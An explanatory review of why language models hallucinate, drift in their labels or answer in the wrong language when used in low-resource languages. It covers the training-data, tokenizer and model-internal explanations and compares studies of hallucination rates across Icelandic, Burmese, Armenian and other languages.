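# Hallucination and Unreliable Zero-Shot Behaviour of Language Models in Low-Resource Languages

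## Low-resource languages, zero-shot use and the three kinds of failure

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. People use these models to answer questions, translate, summarise and sort documents. Most of their training text is in English and a few other widely written languages, and they tend to be less reliable in languages with little digital text. They may make false statements, label the same document differently depending on the language of the request, or reply in a language the user did not choose. Published studies disagree on whether false statements are more frequent in languages with less text.

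### From next token to answer

The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a fragment of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats the step until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

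No factor in this product measures whether the sentence is true, so a wrong date can be more probable than the right one, particularly if the training text seldom mentioned the event.

Developers usually train language models in three stages, which Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. First, pre-training on very large collections of text teaches the model to predict the next token. This produces what they call a completion machine, which may follow a question with another question. Developers then train the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses, and a model that has had this training is called instruction-tuned. In the last stage, people rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers adjust the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly.

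Data for the later stages of training is scarce in most languages. To build models for Chichewa and Māori, Microsoft's *BYOL* project (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) had to translate instruction-response pairs from five languages with more data.

Instruction tuning makes zero-shot use practical, which means giving a model only an instruction for the task. In few-shot use, the prompt (the text given to the model) also contains a handful of worked examples. *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026) tested both on Luxembourgish news comments, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3, released in 2024 and 2025. The simplest prompt listed five labels for attitudes to language, plus NONE, and asked for a label and a justification. Other versions added a description of each label, worked examples (three positive and three negative per label, and six more negatives), or both.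 From the simplest prompt to the fullest, a standard accuracy score called F1, defined below, rose by up to about 0.3 on its scale of 0 to 1. The fullest prompt added both descriptions and examples, so the gain can't be attributed to the examples alone, but it suggests that a poor zero-shot score may partly reflect an instruction with too little detail.

All the instructions in that experiment were in English, and all the comments were in Luxembourgish. The prompt language is the language of the instruction, here English, regardless of the language of the text being processed.

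### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled datasets, in which people have marked the right answers. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to make this definition precise. It measures unlabelled text by counting Wikipedia pages and labelled data by counting entries in two dataset catalogues, then sorts 2,485 languages into six classes.

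| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | 88.17% |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion | 8.93% |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million | 0.76% |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Bengali | 28 | 1.1 billion | 1.13% |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion | 0.72% |
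| 5 | The Winners | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion | 0.28% |

Most languages that researchers call low-resourced fall in classes 0 to 3, according to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025). Those four classes include 99% of the languages in the table and about 3.4 billion speakers, so the label is not very informative on its own.

A language's class also depends on which data catalogues are counted. In *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, Ranathunga and de Silva (2022) repeated the classification with datasets from Hugging Face, a public repository, included. Eighty-seven languages changed class, 84 of them upwards; Welsh went from class 1 to class 3. They also noted that class 1 contains both Gujarati, which has 56 million first-language speakers and is supported by Google Translate, and Gorontalo, which has 1 million speakers and is not supported.

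Newer work counts words on the web instead. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, filtered almost 100 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and published word counts by language. Zamir and colleagues used that collection to draw four tiers:

- extreme-low-resource, up to 5 million words
- low-resource, 5 million to 2 billion
- mid-resource, 2 billion to 100 billion
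- high-resource, above 100 billion

Russian, with 589 billion words, is high-resource on this scale. A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to its tier. Zamir and colleagues contrast Icelandic, which has few speakers and a strong web presence, with Saraiki, which has millions of speakers and very little text online.

Studies apply the term "low-resource" to languages with very different amounts of text. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) treats Icelandic as a lower-resource language; FineWeb2 has 1.70 billion words of it. *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a review of low-resource work, includes Bengali, although Bengali's 6.15 billion words would make it mid-resource on this scale. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues, 2026) lists only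 about 170,000 words of running text for Fongbe, which about 2 million people speak in Benin, not counting roughly 195,000 sentence pairs with French. Even if each pair added twenty words of Fongbe, Icelandic would still have about 400 times as much text. A result for Bengali or Icelandic is therefore weak evidence about Fongbe.

The source of the words also matters. About 134,000 of the Fongbe words come from a religious website whose terms forbid use for machine learning. Penedo and colleagues found that in 70% of their 1,868 language-script pairs, more than half the documents came from Bible or Wikipedia sites. Such text contains little of the everyday language people use with a chatbot or the practical information they ask it for.

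The counts are also uncertain. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) assembled about 30 trillion tokens, 55% of them English, for *HPLT 3.0*. They count 3.2 billion tokens of Basque, compared with 1.5 billion in FineWeb2. Fluent readers who checked samples found that 66% to 75% of the documents labelled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian.

Some authors doubt that data should decide whether a language counts as low-resource. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) closely reviewed 150 papers and found no agreed definition. Besides data and tools, the papers' criteria included political and economic history, the availability of speakers and experts, and how much say a community has over what developers build. Those differences matter for choosing a remedy, but the amount and kind of text is a more direct measure for predicting how a model will behave, and most experiments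 use it.

### Factuality and faithfulness

A hallucination is fluent output without support. Huang and colleagues distinguish two kinds and give an example of each. A factuality hallucination is false about the world, as when a model asked about Thomas Edison's achievements credits him with the first practical telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell invented. A faithfulness hallucination contradicts or adds to the text the model was given. In their example, the text places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary says the river rises in mountain ranges.

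An answer can fail one standard and pass the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A model that reads it and answers "Paris" is factually correct but unfaithful to the document.

Bang and colleagues would go further and reserve the word hallucination for output that conflicts with the prompt or the model's training data. On their definition, a model whose training ended in 2023 makes a factual error, but does not hallucinate, if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) draws a similar distinction: factuality is judged against an outside authority, and hallucination only against the evidence the model was supposed to use. The distinction is useful to developers because a model that declines to answer avoids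 inventing things but is no better informed. Outside testers can rarely inspect the training data, but they can compare an answer with an encyclopedia or a supplied passage, and the terms factuality and faithfulness fit those comparisons.

A hallucination rate can be the share of tokens that are hallucinated or the share of answers that contain hallucinated content, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Thoresen and Smart estimated both for Icelandic. The rates for Qwen3-14B, from 2025, were 17% of tokens and 26% of answers. For Cogito-Qwen-32B, from the same year, both were 18%, so Qwen3-14B did slightly better by tokens but clearly worse by answers.

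### Three families of failure

Invented content includes both types of hallucination. In one example from Bang and colleagues, a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and the model describes its unique collections of novels.

Label drift occurs in classification when a model gives the same text a different label only because the language or wording of the instruction has changed. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (2025) used a design that can expose this. It kept Russian and Ukrainian Telegram posts unchanged and varied only the prompt language, using Russian, Ukrainian, English, Chinese, Lingala and Burmese. Professional translators prepared the instructions and native speakers checked them. If a model labels a post as a report of damage under the English instruction but as irrelevant under the Lingala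 one, the label has drifted. The study was few-shot, meaning that the model was given worked examples, but the same design works zero-shot. A related fault is out-of-label output, where the response is not one of the permitted labels. In the Luxembourgish task, this would include a sixth label invented by the model or a paragraph of commentary with no label.

The remaining kind of failure is a mismatch between the response and what the user expected. The clearest case is language confusion, where a model answers wholly or partly in a language the user didn't want. In *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama 3 8B kept to Chinese less consistently when the supporting documents were in English. Other mismatches are harder to score, and can occur even when every sentence in the reply is true. A Moroccan who writes in Moroccan Arabic may get a reply in Standard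 Arabic, which is perhaps unsurprising given that FineWeb2 contains 39 times as many words of Standard Arabic. A reply may also be too formal for a casual conversation, or explain another country's school system.

### Precision, recall and error rates

Many studies leave the counting to a hallucination detector, a method or trained classifier that predicts whether an answer, or part of one, is hallucinated. Suppose a detector examines 200 answers and human readers then establish the truth:

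| | Hallucinated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the answer | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Detector passes the answer | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

- Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated: 40/70, or 0.57.
- Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags: 40/50, or 0.80.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67. It is high only when both are high.
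- The false-positive rate is the share of sound answers wrongly flagged: 30/150, or 0.20.
- The false-negative rate is the share of hallucinated answers missed: 10/50, or 0.20. It always equals one minus recall.

The detector flagged 70 of the 200 answers, or 35%, when the true hallucination rate is 25%. Multiplying the 70 flags by the detector's precision and dividing by its recall gives the true count of 50. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) likewise uses a detector's precision and recall in each language to estimate hallucination rates.

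Without such a correction, comparisons between languages are risky. If the false-positive rate in a second language were 0.40 and everything else stayed the same, the detector would flag half the answers in that language, and the model would appear to perform much worse there even though its behaviour had not changed. Thoresen and Smart warn that their detector may overestimate hallucination in this way, particularly in lower-resource languages.

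The same measures apply to classification, where researchers compute F1 for each label and then average the scores. Macro F1 weights all labels equally, while weighted F1 gives more weight to common labels, so it can stay high even when a model fails on a rare one.

### Kinds of evidence

Research on training data and model internals looks for the causes of these failures. It can show that a failure is correlated with some property of the training text or of the model's computations. Much of this research needs open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a mechanism found in one of them may not operate in a larger commercial system.

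Controlled tests keep the task fixed and change the language, often using parallel questions (the same questions translated into every language tested). If the translations are equally good, these tests can show that a difference is due to language, but only for the models and tasks tested. Their results also conflict. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found no apparent relation between hallucination rate and the amount of text in a language, while Thoresen and Smart found the highest rates in Icelandic.

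Native speakers and users can recognise an odd register or a misplaced custom that automatic scores miss, but their judgements vary. When two people checked Czech web text for Oepen and colleagues, one marked 34% of it as unnatural and the other marked 1%.

Some studies test the measuring tools by comparing detectors, automatic judges and test sets with human labels, which can show how far off a published failure rate might be. Other studies test remedies by changing the prompt, the training or the documents given to the model, then comparing the results with those of an unchanged version. A fair comparison can show that a remedy reduced failures in that setting, even if nobody knows why it worked.

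## Explanations from training data, tokenization and model internals

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters can name the capital of Irion County, Texas, in English and German. In Hindi it answers Albemarle instead of Mertzon, and in Bengali it answers Harbor Beach. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, give this example, and researchers have proposed five explanations for errors like it:

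- The model has seen too little Hindi or Bengali text about the subject.
- Its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, cuts these scripts into pieces that are hard to learn from.
- It learned the fact in English and cannot retrieve it in another language.
- It works through English-like internal states and loses the answer when converting it.
- Its training rewards a guess more than an admission of ignorance.

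Researchers have tested the effects of scarce text, failed retrieval and English-like internal states by changing models or their training data. The evidence on tokenizers is mostly correlational, and the explanation based on guessing is mainly theoretical.

### Too little text about a fact

Languages differ in many ways besides the amount of text, so a comparison between languages can't isolate the effect of scarcity. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead created scarcity within one language. They further trained a small English model (572 million parameters) on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, then repeated the training on versions of that text with particular sentences removed.

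For each of 500 facts, the researchers tested whether the model gave the true statement a higher probability than four similar false ones, such as statements naming other Iranian cities as an Iranian's birthplace. Random guessing would score 20%, and the original English model, which had not been trained on Persian, scored 26.0%.

| Persian training text | Share removed | Facts correct in Persian |
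|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | 46.6% |
| Without random sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |

Removing all text about the subjects lowered the score by 14 points, while removing a similar amount of other text did not lower it. This is good causal evidence that a model needs text about the particular fact, and that more of other text is a poor substitute. A model can therefore have had the chance to learn less than a language's word count suggests. The size of the effect may differ in large models, which may need fewer mentions of a fact to learn it.

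### How tokenizers split words

Many current tokenizers use a method called byte-pair encoding. Take the name Mertzon, which Datta and colleagues write in Bengali as মার্টজন.

1. The tokenizer starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text. The English spelling takes 7 bytes. The Bengali spelling takes 21, because each of its seven characters needs three.
2. Before training the model, developers run the method on a large sample of text. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units, makes that pair a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size.
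3. If the sample is mostly English, common English sequences such as "er" and "on" soon become single tokens. Bengali sequences are too rare to earn many merges, so the Bengali name stays in more pieces.

Developers then freeze the vocabulary. As *The African Language Tax* (2026) points out, users cannot reduce the number of tokens a language needs without switching to another model.

*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) compared token counts for 120 items across languages. Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, and about 4.5 times as many with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Older tokenizers could be far worse. Using 997 translated sentence pairs, *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed 19 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Unfamiliar scripts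 are only part of the problem, since Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet, had the highest ratio for GPT-4o.

Some of the splitting comes from the tokenizer's rules rather than from scarce text. Tokenizers usually cut text into word-like chunks first, and merges cannot cross the cuts. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a fault in this step that affects scripts such as Bengali, where many vowels are signs attached to a consonant. A rule that keeps only letters together and does not count these signs as letters splits মার্টজন into five fragments before any merging begins. Developers may mistake the result for a data shortage and collect more text, which cannot fix it.

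Heavy splitting may plausibly cause factual errors, because a name split into nine pieces requires nine predictions, and one wrong piece can turn it into a different name. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested whether splitting was associated with accuracy in 10 models and 16 African languages. Accuracy tended to be lower when words were split into more tokens, but the relation was statistically significant in only about half of the regressions. Each extra token per word was associated with a drop of up to 18.5 percentage points, though in some cases tokenization explained very little.

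These regressions are seriously confounded, because a language whose words the tokenizer splits into many tokens usually also had little text in the model's training data. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) notes that earlier work used tokens per word as a proxy for the amount of training text. A cleaner test would train the same model on the same text with two different tokenizers and compare the error rates.

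### Facts that do not cross languages

No developer can collect every fact in every language, so models depend on cross-lingual knowledge transfer, which means using a fact learned in one language when working in another. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests this transfer with questions based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, on the assumption that a model's training data would cover the subject mainly in that language. For example, Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt into German, has an article only in the German Wikipedia. A Gemini model generated the questions, and human annotators checked them and their translations into the other 11 languages. The final set has 384 questions, each in 12 languages.

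The overall score is the share of translated questions that a model answers correctly both in translation and in the source language. The transfer score is the share of the questions a model gets right in the source language that it also gets right in another language. GPT-4o scored 38.8% overall and 67.0% on transfer, while Olmo 2 7B, a small open-weight model from 2024, scored 1.6% and 17.2%.

When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the original article, its overall score rose from 34.5% to 94.3%, so its low score without the article was not mainly due to trouble understanding the questions or expressing the answers. Naming only the source language raised the score to 41.4%, which suggests that the model had stored some facts it could not otherwise retrieve.

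Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, repeated the test with 20 models, most of them newer. They objected that the transfer score rises when a model simply becomes more reliable in the source language, so they asked each question ten times per language and fitted a line predicting the success rate in the other languages from the success rate in the source language. The slope is their Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score. A HAT score of 75 means that if a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time in the source language, it should answer correctly about 60% of the time in the others.

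| Model | Accuracy in other languages | Transfer score | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5% | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2% | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4% | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18.0% | 53.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4.6% | 32.1 | 48.2 |

The larger GPT-OSS model has more knowledge than the smaller one but is hardly better at transferring it between languages. Claude Opus 4.7 answers far more questions than either but loses a larger share of its knowledge when transferring it between languages. Progress has also been slower for facts than for reasoning. The median HAT score on ECLeKTic rose from about 65 for models with training data ending before January 2025 to about 75 for later ones. On a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, it rose from about 73 to 88.

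Names seem to cause much of the difficulty. Across all models, Bajpai and colleagues measured an average HAT score of 79.1 on ECLeKTic between languages that share a script and 61.7 between languages that don't. On the two reasoning tests, script made almost no difference. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that leaving names in their original spelling recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models lost through translation.

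Piratla and colleagues argue that knowledge usually transfers between languages, but that models are less certain of it outside the source language. One of their questions, drawn from a Hindi article, is when the organisation Kreeda Bharati was established (1992). In other languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash's guesses scatter around the right year, whereas they should land almost anywhere if the model had access to the fact only in Hindi. The researchers sampled ten answers per question from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared averaged numerical representations of the answers. For about 90% of ECLeKTic questions, the average in the source language was indistinguishable from the average in the others. That figure pools eleven languages per question, so it could hide a consistent error in one of them.

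Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, also found signs that models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash store facts they fail to retrieve. Reasoning in the question's language raised accuracy by 6 to 7 points. Letting the model consider where the fact came from and choose a language to reason in raised accuracy by 15 to 16 points.

The Persian experiment was less encouraging. With every Persian mention of a subject removed, the model of Oji and colleagues correctly answered in Persian 39.9% of the facts it knew in English, compared with 24.4% of those it didn't. Some knowledge had therefore transferred from English, but most had not. Transfer also depended on how often the subject appeared in the English text. The typical globally known subject appeared about 196,000 times, and the transfer rate for such subjects was 41.5%. The typical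 Persian-related subject appeared 284 times, and the rate was 25.0%. English is therefore least able to fill the gaps on local subjects, which a language's speakers may be especially likely to ask about.

Both accounts could be right in different settings. A large model may know a fact but recall it inconsistently in a well-covered language, while a small model may fail to connect the languages at all. Piratla and colleagues limit their claim to languages with enough training text, and ECLeKTic includes Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian but no language with as little text as Fongbe. Asking again or in another language can help when recall is inconsistent, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

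### English-like states in the middle layers

A language model computes each token in a series of steps called layers, and normally only the last layer's result is converted into a word. The logit lens applies that conversion to earlier layers to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) applied it to Llama 2 as the model translated the French *fleur* into Chinese. The last layer gave the correct 花, but the middle layers gave the English "flower".

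*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) found the same pattern in four larger models writing French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, mainly for nouns and verbs. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared in earlier layers for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B but only 41% in Aya 23 35B, which had more multilingual training. The researchers also tested steering, in which adding a vector (a list of numbers representing a topic) to a model's internal state can push it towards writing about that topic. Vectors computed from English text generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing, which makes it less likely that the English words are only a by-product.

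An English-like middle stage is harmless if the model finds the right answer there and converts it correctly. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined how often each step fails in Llama 3.2 3B, using facts in English and five other widely written languages. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer ranked first in a middle layer but never reached the output. In the other 78.3%, the model had not found the English answer.

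The researchers then added one vector that made the model's state more like its state during translation, and another, derived from worked examples, that strengthened recall. Together these raised accuracy by 19 points on average, so both kinds of failure could be partly reversed without teaching the model new facts, at least in this small model and in languages with plenty of text.

Newer work casts doubt on the idea that models generally think in English. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) found English-like middle layers in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse but none in mGPT, another multilingual model. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared several methods of reading the same layers, in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and up to 27 languages. The logit lens found much more English than a method that compares an internal state with typical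 states for each language, and the methods often disagreed about which language was dominant. English was also weaker in models with more multilingual training. No ground truth shows which method is right, and the study excluded very low-resource languages. The interventions are better evidence than the readings alone, but they may not describe what happens in Fongbe.

### Rewards for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models invent answers because training and testing reward guessing. In pre-training, errors arise wherever a model cannot tell true statements from false ones. They persist afterwards because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing beats abstaining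 whenever *p* is above zero.

If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, a guess has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of one point, the threshold is 50%. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how existing tests are scored. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so the rankings used in training can create a similar incentive to guess.

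The argument applies to any language, but its consequences are worse in languages where the model knows less. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of naming a county's capital correctly in English and a 10% chance in Bengali. Under ordinary scoring, it should answer in both languages, and it will be wrong nine times as often in Bengali. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, it should answer in English and abstain in Bengali, provided it can judge its own chances. This is an inference from the theory, not an experimental result.

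Bayazit and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning and found little systematic shift toward English in their internal states, even though most instruction data is in English. The reward for guessing applies in both Bengali and English, so it cannot by itself explain why a model does worse in Bengali. It can explain why a model that lacks the fact answers "Harbor Beach" instead of "I don't know".

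## Controlled tests of invented facts in question answering

If models guess when they lack a fact, they should make more false statements in languages where they know less. The largest test, by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, found no such pattern across 30 languages. Two smaller studies, of four and 19 languages, found clearly more false statements in languages with fewer resources. On balance, the evidence suggests that models make more factual errors in low-resource languages when every language gets the same questions, but the results are much harder to interpret when the questions differ between languages.

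### No trend across 30 languages

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues wanted to test questions that call for a paragraph rather than a single name, since people often ask chatbots such questions. They worked in four steps:

1. They took articles from each language's own Wikipedia, choosing only those with at least 2,000 characters and a history of collaborative editing.
2. GPT-4 wrote up to two questions per article, which the article had to answer. This produced 51,133 questions, ranging from 367 in Hindi to 1,998 in Polish. In a manual check of samples in five languages, the article did contain the answer 98% of the time.
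3. Eleven instruction-tuned open-weight models answered from memory. They had about 2 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Aya 23, EuroLLM, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, all from 2024.
4. A hallucination detector compared each answer with the article and marked the tokens it judged to be hallucinated.

The detector was a version of Llama 3 8B that the researchers had trained on about 30,000 English answers containing deliberate errors, machine-translated into all 30 languages. Because it makes mistakes, they corrected its counts:

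rate = (precision × detected tokens) / (recall × all tokens)

Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens and the detector flags 1,000 of them. With a precision of 0.6, 600 of the flags are correct. With a recall of 0.75, those 600 are three-quarters of all the hallucinated tokens, so there are 800 in total. The estimated hallucination rate is 8%, compared with 10% from the raw flags.

The formula requires the detector's precision and recall in every language. Human annotators labelled test answers in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. For the other 25 languages, the researchers used GPT-4 to write answers, insert errors and mark where they were. In the five languages with both kinds of label, the hallucination rates estimated from human labels and from GPT-4 labels were strongly correlated (r = 0.83).

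The formula also assumes that precision is the same in the test answers and in ordinary ones. Precision falls when hallucinations are rarer, even if the detector is otherwise unchanged. For example, a detector that catches 75% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones has a precision of 0.87 on text where 30% of tokens are hallucinated, but only 0.57 where 8% are. Using 0.87 for the second text would give an estimated hallucination rate of 12% instead of 8%. The test answers contained deliberate errors, probably more densely than ordinary answers do, so the published rates may be somewhat too high. This would matter less for comparing languages if the bias were similar in all of them, but nobody has shown that it is.

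Averaged over languages, the models' estimated hallucination rates ranged from 7% to 12% of tokens. The Gemma models had the lowest rates and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 the highest. Averaged over models, the rate was lowest in Sindhi (5.83%), whose Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, and highest in Hebrew (16.81%). Across the 30 languages, hallucination rates did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia.

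Models whose developers claim support for more languages hallucinated more. EuroLLM, which officially supports 35 languages, had higher rates than Gemma 2, which officially supports only English. The correlation was 0.88 (p = 0.049), which implies only five data points. The model families also differ in much besides language coverage, so this is weak evidence that adding languages makes a model hallucinate more. The evidence for an effect of model size is stronger. Models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters hallucinated more than those with 7 to 9 billion, and the difference was larger among models that support many languages.

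### Higher rates in Icelandic

Thoresen and Smart published a conflicting result in May 2026. Their dataset of synthetic hallucinations, MultiWikiQHalluA, covers 215 languages. They trained detectors for 30 European languages but report hallucination rates only for English, German, Danish and Icelandic.

Thoresen and Smart gave each model a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appeared word for word in the passage, with 1,000 test questions per language. The test therefore measures faithfulness to the passage, whereas Obaid ul Islam and colleagues measured factuality. To train the detectors, Thoresen and Smart had GPT-5-mini rewrite correct answers with wrong names, dates or numbers and mark the changes. In the table, the first figure is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated token, and the figure in brackets is the share of tokens that were hallucinated.

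| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% (3%) | 17% (9%) | 52% (17%) | 60% (36%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% (1%) | 4% (3%) | 12% (8%) | 26% (17%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% (2%) | 6% (5%) | 13% (8%) | 27% (20%) |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% (1%) | 6% (5%) | 9% (7%) | 18% (18%) |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% (2%) | 6% (5%) | 8% (7%) | 19% (15%) |

All five models, released in 2025, did worse in Danish than in German and worst in Icelandic. Larger models made fewer errors, but even the 70-billion-parameter model hallucinated about six times as many answers in Icelandic as in English. Four languages are too few to establish a general relation between hallucination and language resources, especially since three are closely related to one another and to Icelandic's nearest neighbours, and none has as little text as Sindhi.

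### The same biographies in 19 languages

Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, kept the subject matter constant by asking six models for biographies of 485 people who had Wikipedia pages in all 19 languages tested. The models came from the Llama 3, Aya 23 and Qwen2 families and had 7 to 72 billion parameters.

They scored the biographies with FActScore, a method first developed for English. A separate model, here Mistral 7B, splits a biography into short statements of one fact each, then checks each statement against Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports, with a penalty for biographies containing very few facts. The researchers varied both the prompt language and the edition of Wikipedia. Before checking biographies against the English edition, they used GPT-4 to translate them into English.

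| Languages | English prompt, English Wikipedia | Own-language prompt, English Wikipedia | Own-language prompt and Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.7% | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| High-resource | 70.2% | 69.3% | 58.5% |
| Medium-resource | 64.7% | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Low-resource | 56.9% | 47.6% | 44.4% |

In every version, scores were lower for languages with fewer resources. The last column is the least informative, because a thin Wikipedia article may fail to support a true statement. Checking everything against English Wikipedia avoids that problem but adds the risk of translation errors. In the low-resource group, models scored 9 points higher when the researchers asked in English for a biography in the target language. The models could therefore produce some facts that they failed to produce when asked in that language.

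The low-resource group contained Bengali, Tamil, Swahili, Malay and Javanese, but models rarely wrote in Malay or Javanese when asked to, and the researchers excluded answers in the wrong language. Scores also varied widely within the group, with a standard deviation of 23 points when models were prompted in the group's own languages and their answers were checked against English Wikipedia. Even so, a fall from 71.8% to 47.6% is probably too large for the scoring alone to explain, since English Wikipedia pages typically scored between 90% and 100% when checked against themselves.

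### Burmese, Armenian and the effect of a passage

Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026), in *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, tested models in Burmese and Armenian but in no high-resource language, so their results can't show whether models hallucinate more in languages with fewer resources. The results do show how much the hallucination rate depends on the task and the definition of hallucination. Trivedi et al. counted an answer as hallucinated if an automatic classifier judged that it contradicted the reference answer.

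The Burmese test had 99 questions about mpox. With a zero-shot prompt, the hallucination rates were 19.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4% for Gemini 2.5, 8.1% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama and 5.05% for SeaLLM, a regional model with 1.5 billion parameters. Some errors could be dangerous. For example, one answer said that children cannot catch mpox, when they can and may become more seriously ill than adults.

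SeaLLM's low hallucination rate is misleading because about 40% to 50% of its answers were very generic, and vague answers seldom contradict anything. Under this definition, a model can lower its rate by giving less specific answers, even if its knowledge hasn't improved.

The researchers asked the models 50 general-knowledge questions in Armenian, first with a passage and four possible answers, then with only the passage, and finally with neither.

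| Model | Correct with passage and options | Hallucinated with passage only | Hallucinated with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 26% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 76% | 30% | 42% |
| HyGPT 10B | 64% | 24% | 56% |

Removing the passage raised the contradiction rate for every model, most of all for HyGPT, an Armenian model. The increase is plausible, but the rates themselves are unreliable. With the passage, Llama's 26% corresponds to 13 contradictions, but human checkers found that 9 answers marked as contradictions were correct. One answer named Tallinn, the answer in the dataset, and was still marked as a contradiction. For Gemini, the checkers' table lists 17 correct answers marked as contradictions, but a rate of 30% implies only 15 contradictions in total, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

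### Why the studies disagree

Counting errors per answer rather than per token does not explain the conflict. A per-answer rate can exaggerate differences, because an answer with more tokens has more chances to contain an error. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of tokens at random, it would flag about 10% of error-free ten-token answers and 18% of error-free twenty-token answers. Tokenizers tend to split Icelandic words into more pieces, which could inflate the per-answer rate for Icelandic. But the per-token rates were also much higher in Icelandic, at 15% to 36% compared with 1% to 3% in English. Splitting could distort these rates too if wrong names were split into more pieces than other words, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

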